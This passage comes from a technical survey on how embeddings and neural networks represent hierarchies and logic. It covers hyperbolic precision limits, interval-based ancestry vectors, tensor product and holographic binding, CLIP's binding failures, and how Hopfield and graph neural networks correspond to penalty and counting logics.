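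The main alternative to the ball is the Lorentz model, which adds a coordinate $x_0$ and requires $x_0^2-x_1^2-\dots-x_n^2=1$. Far from the centre, $x_0^2$ and the sum of the other squares are both huge but must differ by exactly 1, and rounding destroys that difference. In 64-bit arithmetic this happens at a distance of about 19. Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, puts the limit at 8.4 for 32-bit numbers and 2.8 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used for training.

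Training can fail before a point reaches these limits. In the Poincaré ball, Mishne and colleagues find that updates become as small as the rounding error at a distance of about 19, so half the representable radius is hard to use. *hyperbolix* (2026), which presents a software library, reports that 64-bit computation in the ball fails at a distance of about 24.

One remedy is to store each coordinate as a sum of several ordinary numbers. *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) does this with operations that, unlike those of other high-precision methods, run on graphics processors. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to cap each vector's length before mapping it into hyperbolic space. Shin points out that wherever the cap applies, changing the vector's length has no effect on the output. Training then cannot adjust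 the distance from the centre, which is supposed to represent depth in the hierarchy.

Some trained "hyperbolic" models hardly use the curvature. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) examined seven released models that embed images and text together. In all of them, the image embeddings lay so close to the centre, relative to the curvature, that hyperbolic and flat geometry differed by at most 2.2%. The entailment cones had become so wide that passing the cone test was almost no evidence of order. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the training loss, because flattening the space widens the cones, which can lower the loss.

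Shin replies that arithmetic also affects where training ends up. When he removed the 32-bit steps from one published recipe, the scaled distance from the centre after 10,000 training steps rose from about 0.25 to 0.41. This supports his point, although the space is still nearly flat at 0.41.

### Ancestry in three flat dimensions

A knowledge base specifies whether every nurse is staff, not how far apart Nurse and Staff should be. Given a known root, exact distances would answer the logical question, because class A lies above class B exactly when the shortest path from the root to B passes through A. But distances contain much more information than this question requires, and the impossibility result for flat space concerns only distances.

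For ancestry alone, three flat dimensions are enough for a rooted tree of any size or depth, as Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies*, prove. Walk through the tree, finishing each branch before starting the next, and number the steps. Each class $u$ gets a time $s_u$ at which the walk enters it and a time $e_u$ at which the walk leaves it for good. If Staff has the two subclasses Nurse and Doctor, the times are:

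| Class | Enter | Leave | Vector as the upper class | Vector as the lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1 | 6 | (7, −1, −6) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Nurse | 2 | 3 | (5, −1, −6) | (2, 4, 1) |
| Doctor | 4 | 5 | (9, −1, −20) | (4, 16, 1) |

The walk enters every descendant of a class between entering and leaving that class, and enters everything else before or after. The vectors turn this into a dot product:

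$$a_u=(s_u+e_u,\,-1,\,-s_ue_u),\qquad b_v=(s_v,\,s_v^2,\,1),$$

$$a_u\cdot b_v=(e_u-s_v)(s_v-s_u).$$

The product is positive exactly when $s_v$ lies between $s_u$ and $e_u$. For Staff over Nurse it is $14-4-6=4$, so we conclude that every nurse is staff. For Nurse over Doctor it is $20-16-6=-2$, so we don't conclude that every doctor is a nurse. Only a class paired with itself scores 0, so counting 0 as a yes adds only statements like "every nurse is a nurse."

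This repeats the polynomial construction for query answers, with a single pair of zero crossings because all descendants of a class are consecutive in the order of the walk. Some trees need three dimensions, such as one in which five classes each have one subclass of their own.

The times must be stored exactly, but this takes few bits. For a tree with 82,000 classes, about the size of WordNet, the largest entry is below 27 billion, so it fits in 35 bits. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, even if the tree is one long chain.

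New classes can be added later. If Surgeon goes under Doctor with the times 4.4 and 4.6, the readout then puts Surgeon under Staff too, without anybody having listed this. This depends on keeping the time intervals nested, because the readout checks only where the lower class's interval begins. With the intervals 1 to 4, 3 to 8 and 6 to 7, it would put the first class above the second and the second above the third, but not the first above the third. A readout that checks whether one whole interval contains the other would avoid this inconsistency, but the dot product has the advantage that search software already computes it quickly.

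### Classes with several parents

Real hierarchies are rarely trees. Suppose a charge nurse is both a nurse and a manager, and the walk reaches Charge nurse through Nurse. The walk then enters and leaves Staff at times 1 and 8, Nurse at 2 and 5, Charge nurse at 3 and 4, and Manager at 6 and 7. The score for Manager over Charge nurse is $(7-3)(3-6)=-12$, so the readout misses this inclusion.

A fourth coordinate can fix this. The coordinate is 4 in the upper-class vectors of Manager and everything above it, 4 in the lower-class vectors of Charge nurse and everything below it, and 0 elsewhere. This raises the score for Manager over Charge nurse by 16, to 4. The only other score that changes is Staff over Charge nurse, which was already positive.

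The link from Manager to Charge nurse is a *cross-edge*, a link between two classes where neither is above the other in the chosen tree. Gokhale and colleagues prove that a hierarchy with $k$ cross-edges needs at most $3+k$ dimensions, one extra for each cross-edge. Fewer may be enough, and in this example three would be, using vectors that don't come from the walk.

Hierarchies with several parents per class, though, can need many dimensions. Suppose there are $n$ classes, half upper and half lower, and each upper class can include any subset of the lower ones. There are $n^2/4$ possible links, and so $2^{n^2/4}$ different hierarchies. Vectors in $d$ dimensions can produce too few sign patterns to represent all of these unless $d$ is on the order of $n$.

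*Treewidth* is a finer measure. It is 1 for a tree and small for any graph that one can keep splitting into balanced parts by removing a few nodes at a time. The construction removes such a set of nodes and encodes the two remaining parts separately, in the same coordinates. Two more coordinates subtract a large number from the score of any pair with one class in each part. Each removed node also gets a coordinate that adds an even larger number to a pair's score if a path from the upper class to the lower one passes through that node.

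| Hierarchy with $n$ classes | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions that some cases need |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 3 | 3 |
| $k$ cross-edges | $3+k$ | on the order of $k^{1/4}$, or $\frac{k\log(n^2/k)}{n\log n}$ if that is larger |
| Treewidth $t$ | on the order of $t\log n$ | on the order of $t/\log(n/t)$ |
| Any acyclic graph | on the order of $n$ | on the order of $n$ |

Treewidth and the number of cross-edges can differ widely, so neither measure replaces the other. If every class in a chain of $n$ classes links directly to all the classes below it, the hierarchy has no cross-edges but its treewidth is $n-1$. If the classes are instead arranged in layers of two, and each class links to both classes in the next layer, the treewidth is constant but the number of cross-edges is proportional to $n$.

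Gokhale and colleagues tested the treewidth construction on WordNet, the Gene Ontology and Cora, a graph of citations between papers. They compared it with the construction in *Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025), which gives every class a random vector and retrieves a class's ancestors by using the sum of their vectors as the query. The last three columns show the share of ancestors that this random construction retrieved.

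| Dataset | Nodes | Dimensions for exact retrieval | Random, 128 dimensions | Random, 512 | Random, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 82,000 | 152 | 50.9% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Cora | 2,700 | 192 | 82.0% | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| Gene Ontology | 24,000 | 492 | 53.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |

The exact construction needs the whole hierarchy in advance. You et al. also trained vectors on pairs of a class and one of its ancestors, and found that retrieval got worse as the ancestor got farther away and took more steps to derive. Training on more of the distant pairs worsened results on close ones. Training first on all pairs and then only on distant ones worked better, and raised the recall of distant ancestors on WordNet from 19% to 76%. With 64 dimensions, the trained vectors retrieved 92.3% of all ancestors, far more than the random construction did, but without a guarantee of exactness.

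### RegD: flat regions with a hyperbolic distance

Yang and Chen (2026), in *RegD*, try to get the benefits of hyperbolic space from ordinary balls and boxes. They measure how much two balls differ, with centres $c_1,c_2$ and radii $r_1,r_2$, by

$$\frac{\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert^2+(r_1-r_2)^2}{r_1r_2}.$$

Small balls are far apart on this measure even if their centres are close, so a class can contain any number of well-separated subclasses. Yang and Chen prove that the measure ranks pairs exactly as hyperbolic distance does if each ball in $n$ dimensions is treated as a point in $(n+1)$-dimensional hyperbolic space, with the radius as the extra coordinate. The method therefore combines flat regions with hyperbolic distances. Its practical advantage is that it works with ordinary training software and existing methods for ontologies.

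A second measure, $\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert+r_2-r_1$, is zero or negative exactly when the second ball lies inside the first. The readout multiplies the first measure by a weight $\lambda$, adds the second, and predicts an inclusion if the total is below a threshold. This total no longer tests for containment. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a first ball of radius 1, a ball of radius 0.01 at its centre gets a total of 8.8. A ball of radius 0.5 whose centre is 0.6 away lies partly outside the first ball but gets only 0.22, so any threshold high enough to accept the contained ball also accepts this one.

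Yang and Chen also prove that two dimensions are enough to represent any hierarchy exactly by containment. They assign each class a corner of a regular polygon and represent the class by the convex hull of its own corner and its descendants' corners. No corner lies in the convex hull of other corners, so there are no false inclusions. But describing a region this way means listing all the class's descendants, so the description grows with their number. Yang and Chen call this impractical and instead train balls and boxes, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

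In the experiments, models received only the direct links of a hierarchy and had to identify the inclusions that follow from them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. ShadowCone is a more recent relative of entailment cones, and ELBE is the box method for ontologies that appeared earlier.

| Method | WordNet mammals, 2 dimensions | WordNet nouns, 5 dimensions | MCG, a large concept graph, 5 dimensions |
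|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment cones | 54.4 | 29.2 | 25.3 |
| ShadowCone (best variant) | 57.7 | 45.2 | 36.8 |
| ELBE | 30.3 | 30.7 | 48.4 |
| RegD with boxes | 64.9 | 53.8 | 50.7 |
| RegD with balls | 62.7 | 58.4 | 44.9 |

RegD does best on all three but is still far from exact, even though every correct inclusion in the test can be derived by simply chaining training links.

### What hyperbolic geometry still offers

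If the task is to preserve distances in very few dimensions, hyperbolic space keeps its advantage. It may also make hierarchies easier to learn. Rawal and Vishwanath (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, consider a tree with $m$ children per node and depth $R$, embedded in a flat ball of fixed size with $k$ dimensions. There are so many leaves that some pair from distant branches must end up very close together. A readout that separates them has to change very steeply, by a factor that grows roughly as

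$$m^{R/(2k)}.$$

Learning such a steep function can take exponentially many examples. With a suitable hyperbolic embedding, on the order of $mR\log m$ examples are enough to learn to find the right branch at each level.

The exponent shrinks as the number of flat dimensions grows. For a binary tree of depth 20, the factor is 32 in two dimensions and 1.4 in twenty, so the result favours hyperbolic space mainly when there are few dimensions. It is consistent with the three-dimensional construction, which is exact but separates some classes by a very small margin relative to the length of the vectors.

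Experiments with trained models have given mixed results. *Hierarchical Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry* (2025) reports that hyperbolic language models clearly beat flat ones at predicting inclusions several steps apart, with larger gains on more tree-like data. *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (2024) finds that careful tuning closes much of the gap for knowledge graphs. But tuning raised the best flat model's mean reciprocal rank on WN18RR only from 0.463 to 0.466, so the gap must already have been small. In *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (2026), flat models chose the correct class 4 to 6 percentage points more often, but hyperbolic models were better at placing sibling classes near each other.

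### Inclusion is only one kind of rule

A hierarchy contains only the subsumption part of a logic, the statements that one class includes another. Of the hospital's three rules about classes, only "every nurse is staff" is of this kind. Xiong and colleagues list transitivity and trees as the structural requirements for embedding hierarchies, and add intersection, union, negation and exclusion for ontologies.

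The three-dimensional construction cannot express these. If neither of two classes includes the other, both scores are negative, whether or not the classes can share members. The construction therefore cannot distinguish Staff and Visitor, which exclude each other, from Prescriber and Dispenser, which don't. Entailment cones have no region for "nurse and manager", because the overlap of two cones is generally not a cone. RegD can represent this overlap if it uses boxes, but then the rule about prescribers, dispensers and auditors causes the same problem as before.

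## Storing structured expressions with tensor products

The methods described so far assign vectors or regions to individuals, classes and relations. Other systems need one vector for a whole expression, such as a rule just typed into a prompt. Adding the vectors of the parts loses their order, so "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P" get the same vector. Cognitive scientists call the problem of linking each part to its position the *binding problem*.

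One could give "P as antecedent" (the "if" part) and "P as consequent" (the "then" part) unrelated vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that natural language would then need an impractically large number of vectors, one for every word in every position. The vectors would also not show that both combinations involve P.

### Fillers, roles and exact recovery

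Smolensky instead computes the vector for each combination from two others. The *filler* is the content, here P or Q, and the *role* is the position it occupies. The tensor product of a filler $f$ and a role $r$ is the table of all products of a coordinate of $f$ with a coordinate of $r$, or $f r^{\mathsf T}$ in matrix notation. The whole expression is the sum of these tables:

$$T=\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

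Let P be (1,0), Q (0,1), the antecedent role (1,0) and the consequent role (1,1). The two conditionals now have different matrices:

$$\text{if P, then Q}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{if Q, then P}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the first matrix by (1,−1) gives (1,0), which is P, and multiplying it by (0,1) gives (0,1), which is Q. Multiplying the second matrix by the same two vectors gives Q and P, respectively.

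This recovery, called *unbinding*, works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To prove it, take a role $r_j$ and subtract its projection onto the space spanned by the other roles. The remainder $w$ is not zero, because $r_j$ lies outside that space. It is perpendicular to every other role, and its dot product with $r_j$ is $\lVert w\rVert^2$. The unbinding vector $u_j=w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ therefore has dot product 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with the rest, so

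$$T u_j=\sum_i f_i\,(r_i\cdot u_j)=f_j .$$

In the example, the antecedent role minus its projection onto the consequent role is (0.5,−0.5), and dividing by 0.5 gives (1,−1).

The fillers don't have to be independent. A thousand atoms can share ten dimensions as long as their vectors differ. But if the roles are dependent, different expressions can get the same matrix. For example, if we add a role for exceptions with the vector (2,1), the sum of the other two role vectors, then "P as exception" has the same matrix as "if P, then P". McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be very accurate in practice without independence, but is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

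Smolensky calls a representation *faithful* if different structures get different vectors and no structure gets the zero vector. This is a much weaker property than strong faithfulness, because it doesn't concern what follows from the structures. Whether a representation is faithful also depends on the choice of roles. One older scheme describes each symbol by its two neighbours instead of its position. Under that scheme, "not not not P" and "not not not not P" consist of the same set of symbol-and-neighbour combinations, because the extra "not" stands between two others, as the middle one already does. The two expressions therefore get the same vector, although one is the negation of the other.

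Storing several rules in one matrix can also lose track of which condition goes with which conclusion. Adding the matrices for "if nurse, then staff" and "if patient, then guest" gives the same result as adding those for "if nurse, then guest" and "if patient, then staff", because both sums contain the same four combinations. Smolensky gives an equivalent example with the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, whose vectors are always linearly dependent, however one represents the combinations. To keep the rules apart, one can add another layer of roles, such as "first rule" and "second rule".

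### The price of nesting

Each layer of roles multiplies the size of the representation. A filler with $d_F$ coordinates and a role with $d_R$ coordinates produce $d_F d_R$ numbers. If the filler is itself a conditional, its matrix has to be combined with a further role, and after $k$ levels there are

$$d_F\,d_R^{\,k}$$

numbers. Suppose each of the hospital's 63 atoms has its own dimension and there are two roles. A simple conditional takes 126 numbers, and a formula with ten levels takes 64,512. That is enough for a full tree with 1,024 atoms at its tips, but a chain such as "if P, then if Q, then if R…" takes just as many numbers at that depth and contains only 11 atoms. Smolensky suggested capping the depth, for example at four levels.

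### Compressing the product

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, keeps the size constant. He combines two vectors of length $n$ by *circular convolution*, which produces another vector of length $n$:

$$t_j=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\,x_{j-k},$$

where subscripts below zero wrap around to the end. This computes the same products as the tensor product but adds them up in groups of $n$. With $n=3$, for example, the nine products become three sums, the first of which is $c_0x_0+c_2x_1+c_1x_2$. The result can serve as a filler in a larger structure without taking up more space.

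Decoding uses a similar operation, circular correlation, which recovers $x$ only approximately. Plate draws the coordinates of all vectors at random, with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. The decoded vector is $x$ plus noise that has about the same variance in each coordinate as $x$ itself. With 512 coordinates, the decoded vector's dot product with the right item is still close to 1, while its dot product with a wrong one is typically about 0.06, so a separate *clean-up memory* containing the vectors of all known items can return the right one. Plate estimates that 512 coordinates can comfortably store three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. Identifying those pairs takes only about 60 bits.

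Convolution also ignores the order of the vectors, which is a drawback for logic. In "if (if P, then Q), then (if R, then S)", Q is the consequent of the antecedent and R is the antecedent of the consequent. Convolution gives these two positions the same role vector, so swapping Q and R leaves the formula's vector unchanged. But if R is true and the other three atoms are false, the original formula is false and the swapped one is true. Applying a fixed random shuffle to the coordinates at each level distinguishes the two positions.

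Plate's method belongs to a family called *vector symbolic architectures*, which combine vectors of constant length by a form of multiplication (*binding*) and a form of addition (*bundling*). In the MAP ("multiply, add, permute") architectures, each symbol is a random list of 1s and −1s, and binding multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate.

| Method | Numbers needed to bind vectors of length $n$ | Recovery from a single pair | Recovery from a sum of pairs |
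|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | $n^2$ | exact | exact if the roles are independent |
| Circular convolution | $n$ | noisy | noisier with each pair |
| MAP-I, which keeps sums as they are | $n$ | exact, since each coordinate squared is 1 | noisier with each pair |
| MAP-B, which rounds sums to 1 or −1 | $n$ | exact | noisier with each pair, and dependent on the order of addition |

### How many pairs fit

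Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove bounds on the number of dimensions these methods need. For MAP-B, suppose a vector stores $n$ pairs of a key and a value, with no key used twice, and the vocabulary has $d$ symbols. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, a threshold test correctly determines which pairs are present if the number of dimensions is on the order of

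$$n\,\log(d/\delta).$$

Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed. A larger vocabulary or a lower error rate requires far fewer additional dimensions, because vocabulary size and error rate appear only inside the logarithm.

The growth is linear because every stored pair makes the others harder to detect. In MAP-B, rounding takes a majority vote in each coordinate. With three pairs, each pair matches the result in 75% of coordinates. With 101 pairs, each matches in only 54%, and telling 54% from the 50% expected of an absent pair takes many more coordinates. MAP-I does not round, but its bound for testing whether a sum contains a given symbol also grows linearly with the number of symbols in the sum, because each symbol adds noise.

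The order of the votes matters too. If one adds vectors one at a time and rounds after each step, the first of $r$ vectors agrees with the result with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1{2^r}.$$

If a system adds eleven vectors one at a time and rounds after each addition, the first vector matches the result in about 50.05% of entries, compared with 62% if the system adds all eleven before rounding. A system that learns rules one after another and rounds each time will therefore soon lose the earliest ones. MAP-I avoids this because it never rounds.

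In practice, capacity is close to a hard limit. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) reports that errors increase slowly until a vector reaches its capacity and rapidly after that. Plate's original method had the lowest capacity of those tested, partly because of numerical instability. After a correction that gives all frequency components of a vector the same size, the method's capacity grew linearly with dimension, as Plate's theory predicts, and matched that of the best method tested.

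### Superposition

Vector symbolic architectures work because high-dimensional spaces contain very many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. If we draw a million random vectors of 1,000 signs (+1 or −1), the chance is at least 97% that every pair has a cosine between −0.25 and 0.25. Interpretability researchers call storing more features than dimensions *superposition* and suspect that trained networks use it widely. The designer of a vector symbolic architecture chooses the directions, whereas a network has to learn them.

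A sum of such vectors can be read exactly if few features are present at once. Suppose $n$ features are present and all cosines between different features are at most $1/(2n)$ in size. A present feature scores above 1/2, because the other $n-1$ can lower its score of 1 by less than 1/2. An absent feature scores at most 1/2, so a threshold at 1/2 gives the right answer for every set of $n$ features. The million random vectors have this guarantee only for pairs, since $1/(2\cdot2)=0.25$. Somewhat larger sets usually work as well, because random errors partly cancel, but some will fail.

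Superposition alone doesn't solve the binding problem. A network may have a million directions and still have none that distinguishes "if P, then Q" from its converse.

### Binding in CLIP

Binding partly succeeds in CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and captions in a common space. When CLIP matches pictures to captions, it detects that a scene contains something red, something blue, a cube and a sphere, but it often can't distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Yet a simple classifier can make this distinction when trained on only CLIP's image vectors or only its text vectors.

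In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trace this to how CLIP builds its vectors. The vector for a scene with two objects is approximately the sum of one vector per object. Such sums account for 92% of the variance in the text vectors and 84% in the image vectors for one synthetic dataset. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gives roughly the vector for the scene with that object replaced. The object vectors also carry the information about binding. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the object vectors from the text vectors, an object classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 4%. Subtracting only the average vectors for colours and shapes left it at 99%.

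The difficulty is how CLIP gets from "red" and "cube" to the vector for a red cube. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict scene vectors from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors usually showed the right colours and shapes, but the predicted image vectors identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. CLIP seems to treat each combination more or less as a separate item, an approach that Zhang and McCoy consider hopeless for language. If so, its image and text encoders have no shared rule that would make them agree on a new combination.

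This limit does not apply to all embedding models. Uselis and colleagues trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes, and these learned to recognize objects that were not in their training data. With 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them, and with 2,500 or more, about 30%. The test was whether a model scored the objects in a scene higher than those made by swapping their properties.

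Sums of colour and shape vectors could not reproduce the successful models' scene vectors well enough to identify objects, but sums that also included the vectors' coordinate-by-coordinate products could. Across about 500 models, those that generalized better were easier to approximate with products. This use of multiplication resembles binding in the MAP architectures, except that the best formula multiplied the properties of both objects together instead of binding each object separately. All the scenes were synthetic, so the experiments don't show how much data a model would need to learn binding from ordinary photographs.

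### Storing a rule and applying it

Unbinding returns the parts of a stored rule, but drawing a conclusion from the rule takes a further operation. Let $M$ be the matrix for "if P, then Q", $u_a$ and $u_c$ the unbinding vectors for antecedent and consequent, and $f$ a known fact. The expression

$$(M u_a\cdot f)\;M u_c$$

compares the antecedent with the fact and multiplies the consequent by the result. It gives Q if the fact is P, and zero if the fact is Q. But swapping $u_a$ and $u_c$ gives an equally simple operation that infers P from Q, which is a fallacy. The stored matrix is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which inferences a network will draw. Exact storage is compatible with valid inference, invalid inference or none at all.

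One can also store a rule as a matrix that maps its condition to its conclusion. If the atoms have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the matrix $W=QP^{\mathsf T}$ turns P into Q and every other atom into zero. Adding such matrices keeps their rules separate, so the sum for the rules about nurses and patients turns "nurse" into "staff" and not into "guest". Applying the sum twice follows chains of two rules. However, the supervision rule has two conditions, and no linear map can require both. If a linear map produces a conclusion from the sum of two facts, it must produce at least part of that conclusion from one of them alone.

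### Evaluating formulas with tensors

Grefenstette (2013), in *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics*, builds most of a predicate calculus from such maps. "True" is the vector (1,0) and "false" is (0,1). Every individual has its own dimension, and a class is a matrix with one column per individual. Suppose that, of Ana, Ben and Carl, only Ana is a nurse. Then

$$\text{Nurse}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Nurse}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

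so "Ana is a nurse" comes out true. A relation is a three-dimensional table that takes two individuals in turn. The connectives are fixed tables as well. "If… then" can be written as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&1\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where the columns give the result when both parts are true, only the first is, only the second is, and neither is. Any formula without quantifiers ("all" and "some") can be evaluated in this way, without error.

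This calculus evaluates formulas in one situation and does not derive what a knowledge base entails. The matrix for Nurse must assign Ben a definite truth value, even if the hospital's records don't show whether he is a nurse. The tables can also be applied to probabilities, such as (0.5, 0.5), but the result is then calculated as if the two parts of a formula were independent. "P or not P" therefore gets a probability of 0.75 instead of 1, as it did with the product connectives of fuzzy logic.

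Quantifiers don't fit the linear scheme. To decide whether "some nurse treats Carl" is true, we need the whole set of people who fit the description, so Grefenstette represents sets as vectors of zeros and ones. "All X are Y" is true if X equals the coordinate-wise minimum of X and Y, and "there is an X" is true if the vector for X isn't zero. He proves that neither test is multilinear (linear in each of its inputs). The test for "there is an X" isn't linear because a linear map sends the zero vector to zero, but the empty set must map to "false", which is the vector (0,1). Adding a constant to the map doesn't help, because the answer must change between zero members and one member but not between one and two.

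His construction also leaves out nested quantifiers, as in "every nurse treats some child". The limit applies to systems that compose meanings using only multilinear maps. Neural networks also contain non-linear steps, so they can apply the missing threshold.

### Exact readout from fewer dimensions

Using one dimension per individual is impractical for a large vocabulary. In *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, Quigley (2026) determines how far one can compress the individuals' vectors while a fixed linear map for each class still returns exactly "true" or "false". The minimum number of dimensions is the rank of a table with one column per individual, a row of zeros and ones for each class marking its members, and an additional row of ones. If the readout may add a constant, the minimum is one less.

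Suppose Ana is a nurse on nights, Ben a nurse on days, Emil a doctor on nights and Dora a doctor on days. The rows for "nurse" and "works nights" are (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0). Together with the row of ones they have rank 3, so four people fit into three dimensions. Their vectors must then satisfy

$$\text{Ana}-\text{Ben}=\text{Emil}-\text{Dora},$$

the kind of parallelogram that researchers have often found in word embeddings. No linear readout in these three dimensions can pick out night nurses, since only Ana is one and the equation links her vector to the other three. But one can read "nurse" and "works nights" separately and combine the two answers with Grefenstette's table for "and". Compression therefore affects only the elementary statements, and every connective works as before. Quantifiers also work on the compressed vectors, through a bilinear count of the individuals followed by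 a non-linear decision, such as whether the count of exceptions to "every" is zero.

Relations can need many more dimensions. If $n$ employees are ranked from lowest to highest, an exact bilinear readout of "x ranks below y" needs $n$ dimensions, and so does "x is the same person as y". A readout that only checks the sign of the score needs two dimensions for the ranking, because it can subtract one employee's position on a line from the other's. This is the same gap as the one between signs and distributions in link prediction.

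Quigley then tested two older word embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, on classes from WordNet and on properties that people had listed for everyday things. Both embeddings have 300 dimensions, well above the required minimum, which was at most 166, but no class or property had an exact readout. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than a constant, the median error ranged from 0.51 to 0.89.

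Most classes still pass if the readout can apply a threshold. A flat boundary in GloVe's space separated members from non-members for 159 of the 171 WordNet classes, compared with 87 for random vectors. This test has little value for the everyday properties, because random vectors also separated members from non-members for all of them.

The vectors that Quigley trained directly on the truth values became exact at every tested dimension that met the bound. At 300 dimensions, vectors constrained to be exact could retain 98 to 99% of the original embeddings' variance for the everyday properties and 80 to 83% for WordNet. A shortage of dimensions therefore does not explain why ordinary word embeddings are inexact. But the training included every word in the test, so it is unknown whether exact readouts would carry over to new words.

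Errors can accumulate unless each readout is exact or followed by a threshold. A system can therefore do well on probes for single classes and still get an entailment wrong when it has to combine those classes.

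## Matching a network architecture to a logic

Since neural networks can apply the thresholds that Grefenstette's calculus lacked, we can ask which formulas a whole class of networks can compute. A network class and a logic are *equivalent* if, for each formula, some network in the class computes it, and the logic can define whatever any network in the class computes. If only one of these conditions holds, we have a *containment*. Networks contained in a logic can compute only what the logic can define. If a logic is contained in a network class, then for each formula there are weights that compute it, though training may not find them.

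d'Avila Garcez and Odense list three equivalences: Hopfield networks with penalty logic, graph neural networks with two-variable counting logic, and transformers with first-order majority logic. Only the one for Hopfield networks is a full equivalence. For the other two, the original papers prove containments, and in opposite directions.

### Hopfield networks and penalty logic

A Hopfield network has symmetric connections between neurons whose values are 0 or 1. It updates one neuron at a time, and every change lowers a quantity called the energy, until no single change would lower it further. Penalty logic attaches a penalty to each sentence, and the preferred models are the interpretations whose violated sentences have the lowest total penalty. Gadi Pinkas showed in the 1990s that every knowledge base in penalty logic corresponds to the energy function of a Hopfield network, and vice versa.

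Suppose the hospital's records list Ana as a nurse and, less reliably, as a visitor. Violating the first record costs 3 and the second 1. The rules "every nurse is staff" and "nobody is both staff and visitor" cost 5 each. With $N$, $S$ and $V$ for nurse, staff and visitor, the energy is

$$E=3(1-N)+(1-V)+5N(1-S)+5SV = 4+2N-V-5NS+5SV .$$

The lowest penalty is 1, at $N=S=1$ and $V=0$. The preferred model therefore satisfies both rules and the better record, but not the weaker record. In classical logic, the same four sentences are inconsistent and so entail everything. When a set of sentences is consistent, the lowest penalty is 0 and the preferred models are the ordinary ones.

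But the network can also settle in a state that doesn't have the lowest energy. If Ana is only a visitor, the energy is 3, and changing any one neuron raises it to 4, 5 or 8, so a network that starts in this state stays there. The equivalence matches knowledge bases to energy functions but doesn't guarantee that the network finds the lowest energy.

The energy of a Hopfield network multiplies at most two neurons together, whereas the rule about prescribers, dispensers and auditors needs the product $PDA$. A hidden neuron $h$ that stands for "prescriber and dispenser" solves this:

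$$5hA+5(PD-2Ph-2Dh+3h).$$

With $h$ at its best value, this gives a penalty of 5 if all three jobs coincide and 0 otherwise. The network therefore needs only one extra neuron to represent the rule that boxes could not. But the logic is propositional, and each atom needs its own neuron, so the network has to grow with the number of people.

### Graph neural networks and counting

A graph neural network applies the same weights to graphs of any size. Each layer updates every node's vector by combining it with an aggregate of its neighbours' vectors, such as their sum.

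Let two people be neighbours if they work together, and let one coordinate of each person's vector be 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The following layer computes "works with at least two nurses" for each person $v$:

$$x'_v=\min\Bigl(1,\max\bigl(0,\textstyle\sum_{u}\text{nurse}_u-1\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours $u$ of $v$. With no nurse or one nurse among the neighbours, the result is 0. With two or more, it is 1. The same function computes "and" from $x+y-1$ and "not" from $1-x$. A network can thus use one coordinate for each part of a formula and one layer for each level of nesting. "Works with somebody who works with at least two nurses" takes one more layer.

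Formulas of this kind make up *graded modal logic*, which is equivalent to the description logic ALC with counting added. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) proves that this logic can express exactly the first-order properties that these networks can compute. The networks can also compute some properties that first-order logic cannot express. For example, they can detect that somebody works with more nurses than doctors by comparing two sums. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a fixed number of layers.

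A network that passes information only between linked nodes cannot express "Ana is a nurse and somebody in the hospital is a doctor". Information travels at most $L$ links in $L$ layers, and if no chain of colleagues connects Ana to the doctor, no number of layers is enough. Adding a sum over all nodes of the graph, also called a *readout*, removes this limit. In an experiment with a formula of this form on line-shaped graphs, networks with seven layers and no global sum classified about 90% of nodes correctly, while a single layer with a global sum classified all of them correctly.

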